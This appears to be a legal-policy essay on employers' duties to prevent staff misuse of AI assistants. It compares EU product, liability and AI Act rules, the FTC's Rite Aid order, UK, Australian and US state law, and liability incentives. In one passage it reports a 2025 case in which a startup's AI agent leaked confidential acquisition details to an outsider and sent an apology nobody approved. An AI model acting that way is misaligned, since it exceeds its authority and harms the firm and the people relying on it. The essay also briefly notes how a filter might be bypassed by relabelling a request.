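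In the regulation's preamble, the European Union explains that safety should come primarily from a product's design, with warnings and instructions for whatever risk remains. This order is close to the hierarchy of controls in workplace safety law. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must analyse its risks and write a technical file. For riskier products, the file must also describe the possible risks, what the manufacturer did about them and the results of any tests. The manufacturer must keep the file up to date and available to regulators for ten years.

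An employer could write much the same file before giving its staff an AI assistant, recording how people might misuse the assistant, what the employer tested, what it blocked and what risk remained. The regulation does not require this, because it protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It also covers professional products that consumers are likely to use, but not an assistant that only staff can use, and only for work.

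The regulation is also more lenient than British anti-harassment law in that it does not treat a product as dangerous merely because a safer one exists. A British employer loses its defence if it left out a single reasonable step. A duty modelled on product safety might therefore let an employer keep a mediocre image filter as long as the overall risk was acceptable.

### Liability for defective software

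The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

Member states must write the directive into national law, and many have been slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from the second half of 2026, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, with drafts in twelve other countries. Austria published its draft on 23 October, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

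The EU has reworded its rules on misuse. The European Union's old directive (1985) excluded any misuse "not reasonable under the circumstances". The European Commission's proposal for the new one would have required courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) shows. The final article mentions only reasonably foreseeable use, but the European Union explains in the preamble that this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

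Forwarding an AI summary unread at the end of a long day looks like a lapse of concentration. Turning a colleague's portrait into pornography is deliberate, and a provider would argue that nobody could call it reasonable. A duty on deployers that copied the directive's wording would therefore probably miss most deliberate misuse, even when the employer could foresee it. The General Product Safety Regulation mentions "malicious third parties", but only in connection with cybersecurity.

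US courts have also tried to limit what a manufacturer must foresee. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* (In Compliance Magazine) quotes a court that excluded "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". According to the article, this limit is of limited help because a jury decides what was foreseeable only after the event. A regulator enforcing a positive duty could assess foreseeability beforehand, without an accident influencing its judgement, but it would have less evidence of how people behave.

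Under the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A line under the text box saying that AI can make mistakes would therefore not make a defective assistant safe. An employer's acceptable-use policy is the same kind of warning, and it should carry little weight if the employer could cheaply have blocked the misuse.

#### When the employer counts as the manufacturer

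An employer that licenses an ordinary assistant is not its manufacturer. An employer counts as a manufacturer if it develops an assistant for its own use, or puts its own brand on one and presents itself as the manufacturer. So does a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and increases the risk or changes the hazard.

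Connecting an assistant to the firm's files would rarely qualify, because the provider usually designed the assistant for that, but removing the image filter from a downloaded model might. Even then, it is unclear whether the rule covers a firm that modifies a purchased product only for its own staff, because the directive defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product that was not already on the market.

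#### What the directive leaves out

Any person, including an employee, can claim under the directive, but only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss are not enough by themselves, so a leaked client list or an invented contract clause would not normally lead to a claim. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

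The directive's rules on evidence would be more useful to copy than its rules on damage. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

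A similar rule for employers would put pressure on a firm that refused to hand over its test results or its records of who had used the photo editor. But the directive covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so an employer that had never tested anything or kept any records would have nothing to disclose. A positive duty would also have to require the employer to create the records.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

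The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has applied its Consumer Duty since July 2023. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a supporting rule requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm through action or inaction. The FCA judges a firm by what a prudent firm in the same business would do. Firms need not prevent every loss, and a customer who understood the risks of an investment cannot blame the firm just because the investment fell in price.

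The FCA's guidance gives scams as an example of foreseeable harm. A firm may be at fault if a customer falls for a scam because its scam detection was inadequate, or because it did not properly design, test and monitor its scam warnings. By the same reasoning, an employer that relied on a reminder to check AI output would have to find out whether anyone checks.

Firms must monitor the outcomes their customers get, look for groups of customers who do worse than others, find out why and put it right. The evidence can include complaints and their causes, customer feedback, reviews of individual files, data on how customers behave, and staff feedback and training records. At least once a year, the firm's board must review and approve a report that covers:

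- the results of the monitoring;
- any evidence of poor outcomes, with an evaluation of their causes;
- what the firm has done about them;
- whether its future strategy is consistent with the duty.

Before approving the report, the board must agree on any action needed. The FCA can ask to see the report and the data behind it.

The board of the 2,000-person firm could receive a similar report on its AI assistant. It might give the number of blocked attempts to alter staff portraits, the share of sampled client memos with a false citation, the complaints received and the changes made as a result. The board would learn much less from hearing that 98% of staff had completed the training, because people can complete a course and still forward unchecked memos.

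Outcomes are harder to measure for staff misuse than for most financial products. A bank knows who its customers are and how much they paid, but an employer may never learn that someone made a fake image on its system. If blocked attempts fall by half, staff may be behaving better or may have switched to using their phones. The employer would need to combine several measures, such as anonymous staff surveys, complaints and checks on samples of work.

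Customers cannot sue a firm merely for breaching the Consumer Duty. The FCA enforces the duty, and has powers over financial firms that no regulator has over employers in general. Without such a regulator, an annual report could easily become a formality.

### Australia's rules on scams

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament enacted in February 2025, deals more directly with misuse by other people. It applies to businesses in sectors that the government designates, and the government chose banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms first. These businesses must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams involving their services. They must also report scams to the regulator and respond to affected customers. The definition of a scam includes unsuccessful attempts, so a business can breach its duties even if nobody loses money.

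What counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the business's size, services and customers, and the scams those customers face. The business must also have written policies and ways of measuring whether they work. A senior officer must certify each year that these arrangements comply with the framework.

The duty to disrupt is probably the most useful part for employers. Once a business has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam, it must act before it is certain, for instance by pausing a payment. If it acts in good faith and proportionately, the framework protects it from liability for up to 28 days while it investigates. An employer could similarly suspend a person's access to the photo editor after a credible complaint. This would usually be easier to justify than freezing a bank account, because an innocent employee would lose only a convenience for a few days.

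Banks' methods of detecting fraud do not transfer as well to employers. A large bank sees enough fraud to learn what it looks like, while an employer of 2,000 people might see one sexualised image in several years and have no pattern to search for. But the employer knows who its users are, whereas scammers are usually strangers to the bank. The employer can train its users, restrict their access and discipline them, so it has less excuse for failing to prevent misuse than a bank has for failing to detect a scammer.

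### Rite Aid's facial recognition system

The clearest consumer-law case about a deployer concerns facial recognition rather than a generative model. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of the technology. The FTC Act prohibits unfair practices, including those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The agency can therefore, in principle, act before anyone is harmed, though it sued Rite Aid more than three years after the company had stopped using the system.

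The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid used facial recognition from two outside vendors between 2012 and 2020 to keep suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest" out of its stores. Staff added photographs of suspects, many of them blurry pictures from security cameras or phones, to a database that grew to include at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras photographed everyone who came in, and software compared their faces with the database. If the similarity score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction, but generally not the score. The most common instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

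The system produced thousands of false matches. One photograph triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country in five days. A photograph from a store in the Bronx triggered more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched with a picture of what staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

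#### The missing precautions

According to the complaint, an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid had not considered what a false match could do to a customer. It also ran a pilot without measuring how often the software was wrong. It did not ask either of its vendors for test results, although the first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for accuracy.

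Rite Aid's rules required good photographs, but staff regularly enrolled bad ones. Employees were supposed to receive one or two hours of training, but the company almost never checked that they had received any, and the training material covered false matches briefly or not at all. Staff also had to record the outcome of every alert, but in the last eight months they recorded nothing for about two thirds of them, so Rite Aid had no way of knowing how often the system was wrong.

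Some of the allegations describe staff misusing an internal AI system. Rite Aid knew from complaints and other sources that unauthorised or untrained employees had sometimes used the technology. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe a customer or provide customer service, employees recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them. The FTC treated this as a failure of oversight, because Rite Aid had evidence that staff were breaking its rules and did nothing to improve its training or supervision.

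#### What the order demanded

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If the company used another automated biometric system for security, such as voice recognition, it would have to follow a detailed programme. *Proposed FTC Order Suggests Blueprint for AI Adoption* (Levi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) and *Biased AI systems face the music* (IAPP, an association of privacy professionals) summarise the terms. The last column of the table below lists steps an employer could take with an AI office assistant.

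| Subject | What the order required | Equivalent for an office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Written assessment before use and every year, covering the harm from wrong results and who would suffer most | Written list of how staff could misuse each function, reviewed every year |
| Testing | Tests before use and at least yearly, with sound scientific evidence that results are likely to be accurate | Attempts to make sexualised images or open restricted files, plus accuracy checks on typical tasks |
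| Training | At least yearly, covering how to interpret results, types of bias and known limits | Regular training on fake images, confidential data and checking output |
| Records | Records of inaccurate results; removal of biometric data that had produced two or more | Records of errors and confirmed misuse, and of what the firm fixed afterwards |
| Complaints | Acknowledgement within 7 days and a response within 30 | Similar deadlines, with faster action on images of colleagues |

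The order also required Rite Aid to monitor how well its operators did their work. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) adds that the company had to keep consumer complaints, personnel records, the material behind its assessments and any records showing that it had failed to comply. In guidance to other businesses, the FTC stressed that Rite Aid would have to shut down a system if the company had reason to believe that inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm. A similar rule would suit AI assistants well, provided the employer decides in advance who can switch off a function and on what evidence.

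FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called the Rite Aid order a "baseline" for a fairness programme. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* also quotes him as saying that "many technologies should never be deployed in the first place". Safety law puts eliminating hazards first for a similar reason.

#### How much weight the case can bear

Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* reports that the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with those about facial recognition. FTC orders bind only the company concerned, though others read them as a guide to what the agency expects. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so its compliance with the programme will never provide much evidence of whether such measures work.

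Rite Aid also paid no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. A company that expects only an order to behave better has a weaker reason to spend money on precautions.

### Where an employer's position differs

Unlike a manufacturer, most deployers cannot redesign the product by retraining the model or changing how its filters work. Rite Aid had not designed its system either, but the FTC mostly criticised the company's own decisions about stores, photographs, staff instructions and vendors. An employer similarly chooses which assistant to buy, which functions to switch on, which folders to connect and who gets an account. It can also ask the provider for test results. If the provider refuses, or the contract disclaims all responsibility, the employer can run its own tests or buy a different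 product.

The Rite Aid order is less helpful on deliberate misuse. The company's system did harm mainly by giving wrong answers, which accuracy tests can reveal. A photo editing tool does the most harm to a colleague when it works perfectly and produces a convincing fake. An employer would therefore need to test what a malicious user could make the tool produce. The order did not require this because it was mainly about inaccurate results.

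Consumer law also doesn't protect everyone whom this misuse can harm. It covers the shopper misled by the edited photograph, but usually not the colleague in the sexualised image, because she is not usually a consumer, at least in relation to her employer. A duty on deployers could borrow the risk file, the report to the board and the power to suspend access, but it would have to protect colleagues as well as customers.

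The order required Rite Aid's risk assessment to consider how far people could avoid the system without losing access to the company's services. On this point, employees may need more protection than customers, because a customer who dislikes cameras can often shop elsewhere, while an employee can't easily quit over a portrait on the intranet. The firm could block the assistant from accessing all staff portraits by default, so that employees don't have to ask.

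## What AI statutes already require of organisations that use models

Consumer law rarely protects a colleague shown in a sexualised image, but the EU AI Act has dealt with such images directly since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban to the Act's list of prohibited practices. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

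### Different tests for providers and deployers

The ban applies to both providers and deployers, but Article 5(1a) sets a much stricter test for providers. A provider obviously breaches the ban if it supplies a system intended to make such material, such as a "nudifying" app. It also breaches the ban by supplying an ordinary system if two things are true:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or functions make such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
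2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

This is a positive duty, because a provider can breach it before anyone has made an image. A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. According to the preamble, a deployer may use a system for lawful purposes even if the provider neglected the safeguards, and accidental output is not a breach. The firm of 2,000 people could therefore license a photo editor with no filter, give it to all its staff, and comply with this part of the Act.

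The ban is also narrower than anti-harassment law. It covers a colleague's face pasted realistically onto a pornographic image, even if the body looks nothing like hers. It does not cover a cartoon, or a realistic picture of her in underwear that reveals no intimate parts. It also does not cover brightening or captioning an existing intimate photograph, because the change does not expose more of her. Any of these exceptions could be sexual harassment at work, so an employer's filter that blocked only what the Act prohibits could still let harassment through.

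### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 of the regulation, part of the preamble, lists measures that a provider could use:

- cleaning the training data;
- training the model to refuse;
- safe prompt design and controls on output;
- checks on prompts while the system is running;
- classifying and filtering content;
- restrictions on use;
- detecting abuse;
- a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it.

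The measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output. Providers must consider known and foreseeable misuse, including ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. For example, if users can defeat a filter by calling the picture a medical illustration, the provider should expect them to try it. Once the provider learns of a working bypass, it must take reasonable corrective action.

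The word "demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence, probably test results, and not just a filter. It is less clear how good the results must be. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the preamble accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood, and neither gives a number. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. No court or regulator has had time to interpret the rule.

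A tester who checks for this kind of misuse by trying to undress a photograph of a real colleague without her consent may be using the system for the banned purpose. The preamble mentions testing only in connection with child sexual abuse material, where the legality of testing depends on a defence in national law. An employer would be safer using an invented face that resembles no real person, and should leave any testing for child sexual abuse material to the provider.

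### A firm that builds its own assistant

Many employers now buy access to a model and build their own assistant on it, which probably makes them providers under the Act's definitions. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition of making a system available on the market, which is supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a tool to one's own staff does not fit that definition well, but the ban also covers putting a system into service, even for the firm's own use.

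A firm that only bought a model may still be the provider of an AI system, because the Act distinguishes between the two. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the European Commission's view that an interface is a component of a system, so a firm that adds an interface to a bare model has developed a system. If it then gives that system to staff under its own name, it has put the system into service and faces the stricter test.

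| How the firm got its photo editor | Likely role | When it breaches the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed a finished assistant under the supplier's brand | Deployer | If it uses the editor to make prohibited material |
| Built one on a bought model, or had a contractor build one, under its own name | Provider and deployer | Also if prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate |
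| Downloaded an open model, removed its filter and gave it to staff under its own name | Provider and deployer | Almost certainly on the day it gives staff the tool |
| Set up a custom version inside a licensed assistant, using the supplier's own menus | Probably still a deployer, though the Act doesn't settle it | Probably only if it uses the editor to make prohibited material |

A firm in the second row can't clean the training data or train the model to refuse, because only the model's developer can do that. It can use most of the other measures in recital 12, and it can restrict use more easily than the provider of a public app can, because it knows every user by name. It can also rely on the developer's safeguards, but it has to show that they work in its own product. It should therefore ask for the developer's test results and repeat some of the tests, because an assistant's own instructions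 may make it behave differently from the model the developer tested.

The simplest way to comply is to leave out image, video and audio generation. The ban covers images, video, audio "or similar material", so it probably does not apply to an assistant that only writes text.

It is slightly odd that a firm has more obligations if it builds a careful assistant than if it licenses a careless one. An employer might therefore license one to avoid the extra obligations. The supplier then has the duty instead, so staff are protected as long as someone enforces the rule against the supplier. They have little protection if the supplier is a small foreign vendor that ignores the Act.

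### Whose purpose counts

Suppose an employee uses the firm's licensed image editor to make an explicit picture of a colleague. The employee clearly has the prohibited purpose, but the firm, which bought the editor for brochures, does not. The Act bans use only where "the deployer" has that purpose, and it does not specify whose state of mind counts when the deployer is a company.

On one reading, the employee's purpose is the company's, because a company can only act through people. The firm would then face the Act's most severe penalties for a rogue employee's conduct, and having tried to prevent it would be no defence. The common law would not go so far. The UK Supreme Court refused to hold Morrisons liable for Skelton's vendetta, even in a claim for ordinary damages.

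A more moderate reading has some support in EU law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. If courts applied this rule to the AI Act, a firm would have the prohibited purpose if an employee made an explicit fake of a celebrity for its advertising, even if the directors knew nothing, but not if an employee humiliated a colleague out of spite. This reading seems the more likely outcome, but *Deutsche Wohnen* supports it only by analogy.

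The employee might not be liable under the Act either. The definition of a deployer excludes personal activity, which seems to cover acting out of private spite, even on a work account. Someone using the firm's account also probably isn't using the system under their own authority. There might then be no deployer with the prohibited purpose, and the victim would have to rely on anti-harassment law, criminal law or national rules on privacy and image rights, all of which the Act leaves in place.

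A complaint would hardly change the firm's legal position. If the firm learned that three employees were making these images and left the editor as it was, it would know about the misuse, but that would not establish the purpose the ban requires. A provider in the same situation would have to correct the reported misuse. This is the ban's largest gap for employers, because an employer is best informed about the misuse, and has the least excuse for not acting, after a first complaint.

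### Deployers' duties for high-risk systems

The Act imposes more general duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, a deployer must:

- take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a serious risk;
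- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, if it controls them, for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

The first of these duties comes closest to a duty to prevent misuse. If it applied to the photo editor, and the provider's instructions ruled out sexualised images of real people, the firm would need technical measures or rules to make sure staff followed them. A regulator could act before anyone was harmed. If the provider's instructions were vague, though, the firm would have little to enforce.

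#### Why most office assistants fall outside

Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems, which most office assistants are not. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education, the administration of justice or employment. The employment category covers tools for recruiting, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers, or for allocating work to them. Like the New South Wales Act on digital work systems, it concerns how an employer treats its workers, not how they treat each other. An assistant for drafting letters and editing photographs is not intended for any of these uses.

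The boundary is easy to cross, because a general assistant can do many of these things if someone asks. A recruitment manager might, for example, paste 80 CVs into the firm's assistant and ask for the best ten. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that the draft also covers linked AI agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

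If the provider properly excluded recruitment, the risk passes to the firm. An organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the system's new provider, with far heavier duties than a deployer's. The original provider must normally help the new one with documents, known limitations and technical access, but the European Union exempts a provider that has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Because the recruitment manager was doing the firm's work, the firm would struggle to argue that the change of purpose was private. An employer therefore has good reason to tell staff which decisions they must not give to the assistant, and to block those uses where it can.

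#### The delay

Deployers were due to comply with Article 26 from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those covered through product law. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not yet set up their regulators.

Some systems will stay exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, not each copy, so an employer could buy a recruitment tool in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26 if the supplier first sold the same design in 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers update AI products so often that the exemption may not last long,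 but employers will have to find out which updates count as significant.

### AI literacy, disclosure and penalties

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies to every deployer, whatever the system's risk. It originally required deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union concluded that this was unsuitable for some organisations and too burdensome, especially for small ones. Deployers now only have to support their staff's AI literacy.

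The measures must still take account of what staff already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. The measures must also cover others who operate the system on the organisation's behalf, such as agency workers. A generic video on how language models work would be a weak response for a team that sends AI summaries to clients, because it ignores how the team uses the system. The Commission must publish practical examples, which will probably become the minimum that regulators expect.

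Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, and this duty isn't limited to high-risk systems either. The Act's definition covers realistic fakes of objects as well as people, so a marketing assistant who removes a scratch from a photograph of a chair may have to disclose the change. Disclosure would help shoppers, but it wouldn't spare a colleague the humiliation of appearing in a fake image.

Maximum fines vary widely between these duties. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum for breaching the ban on intimate images as the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of Article 26 or the disclosure duty, it is the higher of €15 million and 3%. If the firm of 2,000 had a turnover of €400 million, the percentages would come to €28 million and €12 million, so the fixed amounts would apply. The Act sets no maximum for an ordinary employer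 that neglects AI literacy, and leaves the penalty to each country.

National regulators will supervise most employers, but the EU's AI Office supervises companies that give their staff an assistant built on a model from the same corporate group, as the large AI developers do. It can fine such companies up to the €15 million or 3% level for breaching any applicable provision, including Article 4. A developer could therefore be fined millions of euros for failing to train its staff, while a bank's penalty for the same failure would depend on where it was based.

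The European Commission says people harmed by a banned system can complain to the regulator or go to court. That helps the colleague only if she can identify a provider or deployer that broke the rule. If the employer only licensed the editor, she would usually have to pursue the editor's supplier.

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado came closer than any other US state to a general positive duty on deployers. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and carry out yearly impact assessments. The duty was due to start on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May the governor signed a law replacing the Act, so the 2024 version will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Critics had said that the 2024 Act's obligations would stifle innovation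 (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

Colorado's replacement statute is mostly about transparency and covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Businesses will have to give notice that they use such a tool and explain adverse results. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. EPIC, a US privacy group, notes that people can correct inaccurate data and in some cases have a human reconsider the decision, but that the law exempts many industries and does not let individuals sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

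Even the 2024 Act would have done little about the misuse that concerns most employers. Its reasonable care standard applied to discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans, so it would have covered a biased recruitment tool but not a leaked client list or a fake image. It was still the best American model for a law requiring deployers to assess AI risks before anyone complains, but it will now provide no evidence of whether that approach works.

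The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, instead mostly prohibits developing or deploying AI with a harmful intention, such as encouraging self-harm or crime or discriminating unlawfully. A discriminatory effect does not by itself prove an intention to discriminate. The Act also prohibits developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful explicit deepfakes. A general photo editor has many other uses, so this ban would not cover its supplier or an employer that gives it to staff.

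The Texas law also gives accused businesses generous defences. A business is not liable if another person used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation itself through feedback, through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, or by following state agency guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the business substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency. The attorney general must also give the business 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

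These defences reward testing and internal review, so the Texas law may encourage some prevention. But a business that never intended harm does not need them. An employer in Texas could ignore every foreseeable misuse of its assistant without breaching the Act, although it would still have to comply with anti-harassment law.

### Whether the duty belongs with providers or deployers

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act addresses misuse at the deployment stage "only indirectly". Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, and all deployers must avoid certain manipulative practices and disclose deepfakes. None of this requires them to anticipate new kinds of misuse. The paper mainly covers criminals who use AI agents or hijack other people's, but its criticism applies equally to an employer whose staff misuse an office assistant.

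There is a good case for placing most of the duty on providers. They develop the models and decide which capabilities to release, who gets access and what security to build in. They also have more expertise than most of their customers. If a provider stops its model from undressing people in photographs, it protects the staff of every customer at once. 10,000 employers writing their own filters would spend far more and get worse results. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that software suppliers in the United States sometimes passed responsibility for risks to users who had little practical control over them. Providers could use a duty on employers as an excuse to do the same.

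However, providers know little about any particular workplace. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These do not include harassing a colleague or taking a client list to a competitor. Filters and refusals work best when the harm lies in a single request. If a salesperson who has resigned asks for clients' renewal dates one at a time, each request looks like ordinary work, and only the employer knows about the resignation.

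Gardhouse and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which a startup's AI agent disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. The model's developer could hardly have known which facts were confidential, but the startup could have kept the acquisition files away from the agent or required a person to approve its emails. Gardhouse and colleagues find it "concerning" that the Act requires so little of deployers, who perhaps have the greatest ability to control agents in use.

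The EU and Colorado divide the responsibility differently. The EU's ban makes the provider plan for foreseeable misuse. Colorado's new law, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, and otherwise divides liability according to fault. If a customer broke the developer's terms by using a general assistant to rank job applicants, the customer would bear most of the liability. That is reasonable if the customer knowingly chose that use, but it gives developers little reason to prevent uses they can easily predict.

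Providers and deployers should each be responsible for what they control. Providers control what a model will produce for anyone who asks, while deployers control who has access to it, which files it can read, what it can send and what happens after a complaint. EU law already places this responsibility on providers for intimate images, and a matching duty for deployers would not be hard to draft. If the provider's test in Article 5(1a) also applied to deployers, the firm of 2,000 would have to find out whether its licensed editor could produce these images, switch the function off or add safeguards if it could, and correct any misuse that staff reported. It would not have to retrain anything, because safeguards need only be reasonable for the specific system, and for a deployer those are mostly settings, permissions and the choice of supplier.

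## How each kind of liability changes the incentive to look for misuse

A duty on deployers would have to cover unreported misuse, which employers usually find only by looking for it. Vicarious liability gives employers a reason to look, because they pay for what they fail to stop, but Arlen (1994) showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that it can also discourage them from looking. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) built on this result in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* to compare liability rules.

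Monitoring reduces what a firm expects to pay by deterring some people from wrongdoing, but increases it by exposing more of the wrongdoing that still occurs. If the second effect is larger, a firm that is strictly liable (liable even when it is not at fault) saves money by not monitoring.

Strict liability still encourages the firm to take precautions that make misuse harder without exposing more of it, such as taking the photo editor away from most staff. Arlen and Kraakman call these preventive measures. They use "policing measures" for monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make wrongdoing more likely to be discovered.

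### A worked example

Suppose one kind of misuse at the firm of 2,000 people would cause $1 million of harm per incident, and the firm must pay for all of it if anyone detects the incident. Without monitoring, there is a 10% chance of an incident each year and a 10% chance that anyone detects it. Monitoring costs $5,000 a year. It cuts the chance of an incident to 5% but raises the chance of detection to 50%.

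Without monitoring, the firm's expected liability is 10% × 10% × $1 million, or $10,000 a year. With monitoring, it is 5% × 50% × $1 million, or $25,000, and the $5,000 cost of monitoring brings the total to $30,000. Monitoring halves expected harm, from $100,000 to $50,000, but leaves the firm $20,000 worse off.

Higher damages don't encourage the firm to monitor. If courts doubled them, the firm's cost would be $20,000 without monitoring and $55,000 with it, so the gap would widen. With the original damages, monitoring would save the firm money only if it cut the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to below 1%.

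The table shows how other rules change the firm's choice.

| Rule | Yearly cost without monitoring | Yearly cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Prevention defence for firms that monitor | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Strict liability plus an expected penalty of $25,000 for not monitoring | $35,000 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability when victims always discover the wrong | $100,000 | $55,000 |

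Under a prevention defence, a firm that monitors pays only for the monitoring. The UK's failure-to-prevent offences and the US *Faragher*/*Ellerth* defence work roughly like this, though the US defence also depends on how the victim behaved.

A penalty for not monitoring also makes monitoring the better choice for the firm if the penalty's expected value is above $20,000. The less often the law can impose the penalty, the larger it must be. If a regulator checks 5% of employers each year, a fine just above $400,000 is enough. If a court can penalise the firm only after an incident comes to light, which happens in 1% of years without monitoring, the penalty must be above $2 million. Britain's increase of up to 25% in compensation for sexual harassment would add at most $2,500 a year to the cost of not monitoring in this example, so British employers' incentive to monitor has to come mainly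 from the defence and the regulator.

### Who pays for the harm that remains

A serious drawback of the defence is that the firm would pay for none of the $50,000 of expected harm that misuse would still cause each year. Victims would get no compensation from the firm, and the firm would have less reason to ask whether all 2,000 people need the tool.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer to make every firm pay for its staff's wrongs and to make firms that neglected their policing duties pay much more. In their main version, the payment equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. The firm that monitors would pay $2 million per detected incident, and the firm that doesn't would pay $10 million. Including monitoring, the expected yearly cost would then be $55,000 for the first firm and $100,000 for the second, equal to the costs to society.

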